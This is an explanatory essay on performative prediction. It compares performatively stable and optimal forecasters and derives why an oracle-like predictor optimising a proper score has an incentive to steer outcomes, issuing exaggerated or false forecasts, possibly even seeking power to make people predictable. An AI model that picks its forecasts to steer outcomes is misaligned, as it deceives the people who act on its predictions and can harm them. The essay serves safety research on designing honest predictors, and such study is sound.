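# Is a predictor safer if it aims at performative stability rather than performative optimality?

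## Two targets for a predictor whose forecasts change the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would itself move the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that a public forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace back to this dispute a young branch of machine learning that studies how models and the data they help produce affect each other.

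*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) introduces the field with the example of a navigation app at the end of a big concert. Suppose the app shows a side road as the quickest way home, at 15 minutes. Hundreds of drivers take it, the road jams, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The app's engineers could try to reduce this error in two ways. They could look for an estimate that still holds after drivers have reacted to it, which researchers call performatively stable. If the app showed 25 minutes, perhaps just enough drivers would choose the side road for the trip to take 25 minutes. Or the engineers could look for the estimates that leave the smallest error after drivers have reacted, which researchers call performatively optimal. That search might end with the app sending everyone onto a motorway whose travel times hardly vary.

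The difference matters for AI safety because of a long-standing proposal to build oracles, powerful systems that only answer questions and would make forecasts without pursuing goals of their own. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the hope that a system which only reports its beliefs cannot acquire a drive to reshape the world. But people act on an oracle's answers, so even a system that only makes forecasts can influence events. An oracle trained for optimality would choose its forecasts partly for their effects, which is called steering. The argument for stability is that a learner aiming at it never compares forecasts by their effects on the world.

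### Stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. The influence map D takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In this basic version the map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. For a single probability forecast, the map reduces to a function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event once someone has announced p.

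Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that deploying model φ produces. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model s is performatively stable if, for every available model θ,

Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(s)).

A model o is performatively optimal if, for every available model θ,

Risk(o, D(o)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)).

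Stability tests each rival on D(s), the data that the deployed model produced, whereas optimality tests each rival on D(θ), the data that the rival would have produced. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, criticizes stability for ignoring the fact that different predictors induce different distributions. A much better model may therefore exist, and nothing in the stable model's data will show it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

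The same restriction makes stability easy to check. A developer can deploy the model, collect the data that follow, fit the best model to those data, and see whether the new model beats the one in use. Optimality has no such test, because the data don't show how the world would have responded to a different model. If predictions have no influence, D is constant and both targets reduce to ordinary supervised learning. Otherwise, neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress.

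Which model is optimal also depends on the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts the squared error (ŷ − y)², which rewards a prediction ŷ for being close to the outcome y, with the loss 1 − y, which does not include the prediction and rewards getting y = 1. A model that is optimal for 1 − y is openly goal-directed. The puzzling case for oracles is squared error and similar losses, where the designers asked only for accuracy.

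### Scoring rules and fixed points

A scoring rule, the usual way to reward accurate probability forecasts, assigns a score based on the forecast and the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q. The rule is strictly proper if S(q, q) > S(p, q) whenever p differs from q, meaning that reporting the true probability has a higher expected score than any other report. Squared loss is strictly proper once its sign is flipped to turn the loss into a score. If an event has a 60% chance, the expected squared loss of a report p is 0.24 + (p − 0.6)². The 0.24 comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for every report, so only p = 0.6 minimizes the expected loss.

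That reasoning assumes that the forecast does not affect the 60%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Without this assumption, q becomes f(p). A performatively optimal forecast then maximises S(p, f(p)), where p is both the report and a cause of the outcome. A stable forecast p′ maximises S(p, f(p′)) over p, with the outcome probability held fixed at the value that p′ brought about.

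A fixed point is a prediction p with f(p) = p, meaning that the probability after p is announced is p itself. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a probability forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, because reporting the true probability uniquely maximizes the expected score when that probability is held fixed. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove this for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove it for any finite number of outcomes. Some influence maps have no fixed point, and others have several.

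The equivalence holds only if the forecaster can report any probability. If a bank has to use a simple formula for all its customers, its model may be stable but wrong about many of them, because stability then means only that no other formula of that kind fits the resulting data better.

### A credit score worked through

Perdomo and colleagues use lending to motivate their framework. A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. Their smallest numerical example is about a biased coin, but it applies directly to the bank.

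Each applicant has one feature x, equal to +1 or −1 (for example, steady or irregular income). The bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θx, and the bank picks θ to minimise squared loss. The actual probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's own effect on repayment and ε is the strength of the model's effect, which arises because people with good scores get better terms and people with bad scores get worse ones. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If θ = 0, everyone gets the same score, the model has no influence, and 60% of the x = +1 group repay.

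Suppose the bank starts with θ = 0.1, which would be correct if its forecasts did not affect repayment. It reports a 60% chance of repayment for the x = +1 group. Those applicants get somewhat better terms, and 63% repay. The bank refits to the new data and gets θ = 0.13. Further rounds of refitting give 0.139 and then 0.1417. The best fit to data produced under θ is 0.1 + 0.3θ, so a stable model must satisfy θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives θ = 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.143. With that model, the bank reports 64.3% for the x = +1 group, which matches the share who repay.

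For the optimal model, θ has to vary in the report and in the world at once. A report p on an event of probability q has expected squared loss q(1 − q) + (q − p)². For x = +1, q = 0.6 + 0.3θ and p = 0.5 + θ. Substituting and collecting terms gives

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ²,

and by symmetry the x = −1 group has the same expected loss. The minimum is at θ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This model reports 75% for the x = +1 group, of whom 67.5% repay.

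| Model | θ | Report, x = +1 | Repay, x = +1 | Report, x = −1 | Repay, x = −1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a world that does not react | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model is off by 7.5 percentage points for every applicant and still has the lower risk. The stable model adds no error of its own, so its whole loss, 0.2296, comes from the randomness of repayment. The optimal model's exaggerated scores add 0.0056 of loss through inaccuracy, but they also push both groups' repayment rates further from 50%. That makes repayment easier to predict and reduces the loss from randomness by 0.0102. Without any influence, 60% of the x = +1 group would repay. The stable model moves that rate by 4.3 points and the optimal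 model by 7.5.

The differences in risk are tiny and depend on the numbers chosen. But the optimal model exaggerates for any positive ε in this example, because the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε) while the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε).

### Four meanings of "safer"

People who ask whether this makes the stable model safer usually mean one of four things, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

One meaning of "safer" is that the predictor has no incentive to steer. This depends on what the selection process rewards, whatever effects the predictions turn out to have. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes it central to its design, and calls a predictor disinterested if its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In the bank example, the optimal model has a loss of 0.241 on the data that the stable model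 produced, which is worse than the stable model's 0.230. The optimal model's loss falls to 0.225 only because deploying it changes the applicants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into what a model achieves by *learning* the current data and what it achieves by *steering* people towards different data. The test for stability leaves out steering, so stability is the safer target in this sense, at least as a definition. It is harder to say whether a real learner trained towards stability would end up with no incentive to steer.

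The two targets also differ in honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honest forecasting because nobody can base a decision on a reported probability that may be far from the real one. The stable bank model meets this standard, and the optimal one does not. Their influence map usually represents the forecaster's own beliefs about the effect of a report, so a fixed point is a report that matches what the forecaster believes. A forecaster with a poor picture of the world can therefore be honest and wrong. The definition in Bengio and colleagues also allows for such mistakes, but it requires reports to be non-strategic as well as calibrated. The extra condition matters when an influence map has several fixed points, because a forecaster could then pick the one it prefers and still report a true probability. Honest reports and the absence of an incentive to steer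 usually occur together, but they are separate properties.

"Safer" might also mean that the predictor has little influence on the world. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any model available to it. Because the measure covers everything the firm could do, it is the same whichever target the firm adopts. In the bank example, where θ can range from 0 to 0.5 so that reports remain valid probabilities, the bank can move repayment by up to 15 points, and aiming at stability does not reduce that figure.

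If the models are ranked instead by how much they influence outcomes, the ranking depends on the direction of the feedback. The stable model had less influence in the example above because good scores helped people repay. Now consider the case where good scores lead the bank to lend people more than they can comfortably pay back, with ε = −0.3. The stable model then has θ ≈ 0.077, reports 57.7% for the x = +1 group, and moves repayment 2.3 points from the uninfluenced 60%. The optimal model has θ = 0.0625, reports 56.3%, and moves repayment 1.9 points. This feedback makes outcomes harder to predict, so accounting for the model's own effects favors a smaller θ. The optimal model is therefore less intrusive in this case, but it is still less accurate, since 58.1% of the group repay.

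When a predictor has little influence, the choice between the targets hardly matters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Here ε bounds how fast the data shift as the model changes, L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The bound shrinks as ε does. But an oracle without influence would be close to useless. Heitzig argues that people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn, and that designers should remove only the oracle's discretion over which way to influence them.

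Finally, "safer" can mean that people end up better off. Neither target takes this into account when the loss measures accuracy. Moving from the stable bank model to the optimal one raises repayment in the x = +1 group from 64.3% to 67.5% and lowers it in the x = −1 group from 35.7% to 32.5%. If repaying is good for borrowers, the first group gains and the second loses. The stable model also affects repayment. In the x = −1 group, 40% would have repaid if the bank had given everyone the same score, but 35.7% do under the stable model. Its forecast for this group is exactly right, partly because it made their terms worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses a version of this problem in medicine.

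A forecast can also become less accurate because it led to a good outcome. Kim and Perdomo describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can send help. If the help works, the pupil graduates and the forecast looks like a mistake. A forecast of the pupil's improved chances would be accurate only if the district still sent help after reading it.

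## How a predictor that optimises its own effect steers outcomes

In the credit example, the optimal model exaggerated its scores because doing so made repayment easier to predict. Any forecaster who maximises a strictly proper score and whose forecasts affect the outcome has a similar incentive. A short derivation separates this incentive from the incentive to be accurate.

### Accuracy and a stake in the outcome

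Take a yes-or-no event, a reported probability p and a true probability q. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that every strictly proper score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a strictly convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and g is its slope. Setting q = p shows that G(p) is the expected score for reporting p when p is true. For any given report, the expected score is a straight line in q, which touches the curve G at q = p and runs below it everywhere else. A forecaster with no influence therefore does best by reporting q.

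The quadratic score, for example, is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. It ranks forecasts the same way as squared error. For two outcomes, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², g(p) = 4p − 2 and g′(p) = 4. A forecaster who reports 70% gets 0.82 points if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. The difference, 0.8, is g(0.7). For any proper score, g(p) is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event after reporting p. This stake is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event.

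With influence, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster maximises G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). The product rule gives the derivative:

g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same expression for any number of outcomes. The term g′(p)(f(p) − p) rewards accuracy, because it is positive when the report is below the true probability and negative when it is above. The term g(p)f′(p) rewards moving the outcome. It is the forecaster's stake in the event multiplied by the rate at which the report changes the event's probability.

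At a fixed point, f(p) = p, so the accuracy term is zero and only the steering term remains. Unless the stake or the influence is also zero there, the predictor can raise its expected score by moving its prediction slightly away from the fixed point, because the gain from steering grows in proportion to the step, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error.

The steering term also explains the pull towards extreme outcomes. Since G is convex, g rises with p. Under a symmetric score such as the quadratic one, g is negative below 50%, zero at 50% and positive above it, so a forecaster gains if an event it considers likely becomes more likely, or if one it considers unlikely becomes less likely. An asymmetric score can put the zero elsewhere, but no score that rewards accuracy can completely remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome, because rewarding accuracy requires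 g′(p) to be positive, which means g cannot stay at zero.

### An event with a 70% fixed point

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and a higher forecast attracts more backers. Let the influence map be

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.5(p − 0.7),

so that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the campaign's chances. The only fixed point is 70%. Under the quadratic score, the expected score for a report p is 4pf(p) + 1 − 2f(p) − 2p². Substituting f(p) makes the squared terms cancel and leaves 0.3 + 0.4p. The expected score rises all the way to p = 1, so the best report is 100%, and the campaign then succeeds 85% of the time.

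| Report | True probability | Accuracy term | Steering term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 75% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 80% | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 85% | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

As the report rises, the accuracy term falls by 0.2 at each step, but the steering term rises by the same amount, because a higher report gives the forecaster more to gain from success. The website ends up reporting a 100% chance of success for something that fails 15% of the time.

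Weaker influence produces a milder distortion. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected score peaks at a report of about 77%, and the campaign succeeds about 71% of the time. The forecaster gains very little, since the expected score is 0.585 against 0.580 for the honest report. With a slope of −0.2, where a confident forecast makes backers complacent, the best report is about 67%. The forecaster now understates the campaign's chances in order to raise them, and they end up at about 71%.

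The size of the error also depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and developers train language models on its negative. Its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit, so a report of 100% is never optimal when failure remains possible. In the original example, with a slope of 0.5, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 90%, and the true probability is then about 80%. The error shrinks from 15 points to 10, but the predictor still has an incentive to exaggerate.

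### How often optimal reports are wrong, and by how much

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score and every fixed point between 0 and 1, some f produces such a case. They start with f(p) = p, so that every forecast is accurate. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ then has a higher expected score than the chosen fixed point. Next they change f slightly so that, for any other forecast, the outcome's probability lies a little closer to the chosen fixed point than the forecast does. That point is now the only fixed point. If the change is small enough, it barely affects the expected scores, so p′ still scores higher than the fixed point even though it is no longer accurate.

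They also show that optimal reports are almost never fixed points. An optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 can be a fixed point only if g(p) = 0 or f′(p) = 0 at exactly that point. (With more than two outcomes, the condition on f is that its matrix of slopes is singular.) If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth maps, with no single value or slope having positive probability, the chance that an optimal report meets either condition is zero. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it also covers worlds where the error would be too small to notice.

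For the size of the error, setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p)

at any optimal report strictly between 0 and 1. Under the two-outcome quadratic score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − 0.5), so the error is at most half the slope. If a forecast can move an outcome by only a fifth of a point per point, the report can never be more than 10 points off. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding limit is about 22 points times the slope.

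Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the quadratic score. For two outcomes and straight-line maps, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. They declined at steeper slopes because reports cannot exceed 100% and because almost any forecast nearly makes itself true as the slope approaches 1.

For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear maps and searched for the optimal report under each. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948. On average, the optimal report was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1, and moving about 11 gives 0.152. The distance from the true probabilities varied a lot, with a quarter of the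 values below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138.

Errors correlated with the strength of influence (0.31), and more strongly (0.41) with the fixed point's distance from a forecast of 20% for every outcome. The second correlation fits the derivation, since the forecaster's stake grows as the odds become more lopsided.

The simulations show that worrying errors can arise without a contrived world. They can't be used to estimate a real forecaster's errors, because nobody has measured how real influence maps compare with these random ones. The model also assumes that the forecaster knows f exactly and maximises its expected score perfectly, and it doesn't show whether training would produce such a forecaster.

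### Whether a better scoring rule solves the problem

Since the score gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, designers might try to choose a better score. The formula for the error shows that g must be small compared with g′, so that misreporting lowers the forecaster's expected score a lot relative to what it can gain by moving the outcome. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential score, g(p) = e^(Kp). The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K for every report, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. With K = 50 in the crowdfunding example, the best report is 72% and the true probability is 71%.

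The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kq), so with K = 50 a given error is penalised about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A model trained on such a score could become very precise around two-thirds and remain poor around one-half. A human expert might face penalties of millions of dollars for some errors and a few cents for others of the same size. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any score with the same guarantee, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

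Even a forecaster who is nearly honest under this score still has a reason to steer. The function e^(Kp) is always positive, so the forecaster always gains if the event becomes more likely. When f has several fixed points, the one with the highest probability scores best. Other proper scores for two outcomes may favour the lowest instead, but the best fixed point is always either the lowest or the highest.

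With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence map of a given strength. The proof uses a kind of error that is impossible with two outcomes. Forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G can be pictured as the height of a surface above it. A report can move sideways along a contour, where the honest score stays the same. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which such a sideways error pushes the true probabilities uphill. The error barely lowers the expected score, because the forecaster's stakes point uphill and not along the contour. The resulting shift in the true probabilities raises the score by more.

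This rules out perfect guarantees but leaves room for good ones. When influence is weak, the proof shows an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 times the strength of the influence, far below the errors in the simulations. A well-chosen score might therefore reduce the problem considerably for three or more outcomes, although the exponential trick no longer solves it.

Another proposal is for the principal to ask what will happen under each available action, since people often react to a forecast by choosing an action. Boeken and colleagues show that this can restore a well-defined true answer. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, the probability given each action no longer depends on the forecast. However, ordinary proper scores still fail to elicit that answer. Their example, adapted from work by Othman and Sandholm, can be framed as a choice between two treatments.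 One cures half of all patients and the other a quarter, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to the better treatment and has an expected squared loss of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment cures only 20%, the doctor picks the other one and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because patients receive only the other treatment, for which the forecast is accurate.

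Boeken and colleagues go on to prove that, without further assumptions about how people choose actions, no ordinary score that depends on the forecast at all can reliably elicit true answers. One of their remedies is to score only the accuracy part of the loss. If n similar outcomes follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them turn out positive, the forecaster's penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

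On average, the subtracted term cancels the contribution of chance variation in s, leaving (q − p)², the squared gap between the true probability and the report. The forecaster therefore gets no reward for making success more predictable. In the crowdfunding example, the squared gap equals 0.25(p − 0.7)², which is smallest at an honest report of 70%.

This remedy is the best answer to the objection that optimality always rewards steering, but it needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast. It can therefore work for a lender with thousands of borrowers, but not for someone forecasting a single war. The argument also assumes that the forecaster knows how outcomes respond to the forecast. A forecaster that is unsure of q expects a larger gap where it is more uncertain, so it still has a reason to steer towards situations whose probabilities it knows well.

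### Learning and steering

For whole models, the same division appears as the split between learning and steering. In their work on performative power, Hardt and colleagues compare a candidate model θ with a model φ that is already in use, and write the candidate's performative risk as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the candidate's loss on existing data, and a firm reduces it by learning. The bracket is the change in loss from replacing the existing data with the data that θ would produce, and a firm reduces it by steering. Suppose the crowdfunding website currently forecasts 70%. A report of 100% would score 0.40 on campaigns that succeed 70% of the time, which is 0.18 worse than an honest report of 70%. Publishing the 100% report raises the success rate to 85% and the score to 0.70, so the website gains 0.30 through steering, more than the 0.18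 it loses through worse learning.

Hardt and colleagues use a video platform as their main example. The platform can learn to predict more accurately what viewers already watch. It can also reward creators for making consistent videos, so that audiences become easier to predict, or recommend addictive material that keeps people watching. Fitting a model to historical data achieves only the first of these. To optimise its influence on people as well, the platform needs to know how they would respond to models it has not yet deployed, for instance from randomised experiments.

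A firm's possible gain from steering depends on its performative power P, the largest average change it can cause in people's data. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. A firm with little power therefore has little reason to steer people instead of just learning from the data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

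Competition can push optimising firms towards stable models. "Performative Power" considers a market where people spread themselves evenly over many firms, and each firm chooses the best model given what the others do. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point, even though every firm accounts for the effects of its own model. If the firms collude, they act like a monopolist and choose a performatively optimal point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for prediction markets, where prices come close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. An optimising forecaster is therefore a greater concern when everyone consults the same one.

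Such power can be substantial in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which consistently ranking a search result lower distorted traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. From this, and assumptions about how much of a site's traffic comes from Google and how often the site appears in the top two results, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a competitor's traffic. The estimate covers only how a widely used ranking system can affect clicks, so we can't tell from it how much a published probability would influence people.

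### When steering towards predictable outcomes is dangerous

Oesterheld and colleagues treat every incentive other than honest prediction as a problem, and acknowledge that this is a simple view of safety. The case for it is that the score does not depend on whether an outcome is good. Suppose the event in the 70% example is a bank failure. A forecaster maximising the quadratic score would announce certain failure, which would raise the probability of failure to 85%. If the fixed point were 30%, with the same slope, the best report would be 0%, and the probability of failure would fall to 15%. The forecaster makes failure more likely in the first case and less likely in the second only because the fixed points are on different sides of 50%.

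The treatment example shows a similar indifference, since the forecaster halves the patients' chance of a cure to make the result more predictable. The concern is more serious if the forecaster is much more powerful, because a dead or tightly controlled population is easier to predict than a free one. To bring about such a world, a forecaster would need enormous influence and a detailed understanding of how to use it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest studying whether a predictor would use computing power to increase its own influence, which is one way an incentive to steer could become an incentive to seek power.

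But people often want predictions to change outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a medical risk forecast meant to help prevent the condition. School districts likewise predict dropouts so they can send help. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that proves wrong because it leads officials to act.

Optimality can do better than stability in such cases, for example in a collision warning that displays the probability of a crash in a dangerous situation. Suppose a crash follows 99% of the time if the driver does nothing and 1% of the time if the driver brakes. No driver reacts to a reading of 15% or less, every driver brakes at 25% or more, and the crash rate falls linearly in between. The only fixed point is about 23%, where some drivers brake and about 23% of the cars crash, as displayed. Under the quadratic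 score, the optimal reading is 25%. It greatly overstates the danger, which makes every driver brake, so only 1% of the cars crash. The optimal forecaster saves lives here because outcomes are also easy to predict when crashes are rare.

A small change in how drivers respond reverses the result. Suppose they take any reading above 95% for a malfunction and ignore it. A display of 99% is then followed by a crash 99% of the time. Its expected score is 0.98, compared with about 0.87 for the 25% reading that made everyone brake, so the optimal forecaster now displays 99% and nearly every car crashes. A stable forecaster could also display 99%, since that reading is a fixed point, but only the optimal forecaster would select it on the grounds that crashes are now the most predictable result.

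## The argument that a predictor aiming at stability does not steer

In the collision example, a stable forecaster could end up displaying the same 99% warning as an optimal one. The case for stability therefore depends on how a forecaster arrives at its number as well as on the number itself. Treutlein and Hudson make this case for yes-or-no events, and Oesterheld and colleagues extend it to any finite number of outcomes. Their argument has five steps:

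1. The learner adjusts its prediction while treating the outcome probabilities that the prediction brought about as fixed.
2. It therefore never selects a prediction for its effect on the outcome.
3. Any prediction it settles on is a fixed point, and so is honest.
4. Honest predictions are a better basis for decisions than dishonest ones.
5. If there are several fixed points, the learner's arrival at one of them serves no goal of its own.

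Treutlein and Hudson conclude that a predictor aiming at performative stability could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe.

### How a stop-gradient removes the steering term

A learner that uses gradient ascent works out how its score would change if it moved its prediction slightly, and then moves in the direction that raises the score. When the prediction affects the outcome, the full derivative is

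g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p),

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards steering. The steering term exists only because of f′(p), the rate at which the outcome responds to the report. A stop-gradient sets that rate to zero. It is an operation in software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch that passes a number through unchanged but treats it as a constant when the program computes derivatives. If ⊥ stands for this operation, the learner climbs S(p, ⊥f(p)), and the derivative is just

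g′(p)(f(p) − p).

In the crowdfunding example, the fixed point is 70% and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the campaign's chances. Under the quadratic score, the full derivative is 0.4 at every forecast. With a step size of 0.1, a learner that starts at the honest forecast of 70% raises it by four points per update and reaches 100% after eight updates. A learner with the stop-gradient approaches 70% instead. If it starts at 100%, its next forecasts are 94%, 89.2% and 85.4%.

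Ordinary supervised training already behaves as if it had a stop-gradient, so developers do not have to add one. Suppose the website forecasts 70%, waits for the campaign to end, and then adjusts the forecast to fit the result. Under the quadratic score, a success gives a derivative of 1.2 and a failure gives −2.8. If 70% of campaigns succeed, these average out to zero and the forecast stays where it is. Each update uses only results that have already happened, so it does not account for how many campaigns would have succeeded under a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update in this kind of training is exactly the stop-gradient derivative.

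The first step of the argument is therefore true of a common training method, but other methods reintroduce the steering term. A developer could have the system try random forecasts, record the average score for each, and then publish the forecast with the highest average. In the crowdfunding example, the averages would be 0.58 for 70% and 0.70 for 100%, so the system would exaggerate. Reinforcement learning with policy gradients, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, has the same result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) likewise warns that the problem could arise if developers build powerful models without gradient-based updates.

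The training method would matter less if the predictor couldn't improve its score by steering. Boeken and colleagues prove that repeated retraining under their alternative scores leads to estimates that are both stable and optimal. One of their assumptions is that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people choose, which they concede may be hard to justify in practice.

### Why a stable prediction is honest

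Under a strictly proper score S, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points of f. If s is stable, then s maximises S(p, f(s)) over all reports p. Since f(s) stays constant as p varies, and a strictly proper score has exactly one maximum, at p = f(s), it follows that s = f(s). Conversely, if s = f(s), then the report that maximises S(p, f(s)) is s itself, so s is stable.

A learner that follows the stop-gradient derivative can also settle only at a fixed point. As long as g′(p) is positive, the derivative is zero only where f(p) = p. The learner can't get stuck at 0% or 100% unless that end is itself a fixed point, because otherwise the derivative there points back towards the middle.

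A fixed point is accurate if f describes what really happens after each forecast. If f instead describes what the predictor believes will happen, the fixed point is sincere but not necessarily accurate. Training on historical data may produce a predictor that has to rely on its beliefs about how its forecasts will affect outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a predictor could learn a good model of the world, and learn to match its forecasts to that model, without learning to influence outcomes, because influence gives it no advantage on past data.

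### A game between forecasts and beliefs

A predictor with that habit faces a moving target once people start reading its forecasts. It tries to match its report to its beliefs, but its beliefs about the outcome change with the report. Treutlein and Hudson model this as an "oracle game" between two parts of the predictor. The first player chooses the report p and receives S(p, q), where q is the current belief. The second player chooses q and receives

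−½(f(p) − q)²,

which is highest when the belief correctly reflects the effect of the report.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The first player's choice is best only if p = q, and the second player's only if q = f(p), so every equilibrium is a fixed point. In the crowdfunding example, a report of 100% leads to a belief of 85%. The first player then lowers the report to 85%, the belief falls to 77.5%, and both keep falling toward 70%.

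The argument depends on neither player moving first. If the first player could commit to a report and foresee how the second would respond, it would compare reports by S(p, f(p)) and choose 100%, so the same predictor would steer without knowing anything more. People are protected in the oracle game because the part of the system that chooses the report ignores the response, even though another part predicts it correctly. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that the two parts might merge into one large module, and that the result of the game depends on what kind of reasoning the system learned in training.

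They also describe a single agent that would end up at the same equilibria. It follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, and believes that its report is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. That belief is false when readers act on the report. A causal decision theorist with correct beliefs about its readers would have a reason to steer, so this version of the argument does little to show that a predictor that understands its own influence would not steer.

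### Regret and prediction error

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result about a forecaster that makes a long series of predictions. The forecaster's regret is the difference between its total score and that of a comparison forecaster, so the result depends on which comparison forecaster is chosen.

They use an expert who sees each report Pₜ and knows the probability f(Pₜ) that follows from it, but does not know the outcome Yₜ in advance. The expert's own forecasts influence nothing. The best such expert always reports f(Pₜ), so the forecaster's regret after T rounds is

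Regret(T) = Σ [S(f(Pₜ), Yₜ) − S(Pₜ, Yₜ)],

summed over the rounds from 1 to T. Under a strictly proper score and some technical conditions, average regret falls to zero, with probability one, exactly when the average distance between Pₜ and f(Pₜ) falls to zero. The conditions require the scores to have bounded variance and to vary continuously over the range of reports. For the logarithmic score, it is enough to keep reports away from 0% and 100%.

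Under the quadratic score, each round adds 2(f(Pₜ) − Pₜ)² to the expected regret, so the forecaster can eliminate its average regret only by eliminating its average squared error. The predictions don't have to converge, since a forecaster that keeps switching between several fixed points would also have zero average regret.

The crowdfunding example shows how much the comparison matters. The table gives the average regret per campaign for a website that always forecasts 70% and one that always forecasts 100%.

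| Comparison forecaster | Always 70% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the probability that followed the website's report | 0 | 0.045 |
| Publishes the best forecast, with its effects included | 0.12 | 0 |
| Knew every outcome in advance | 0.42 | 0.30 |

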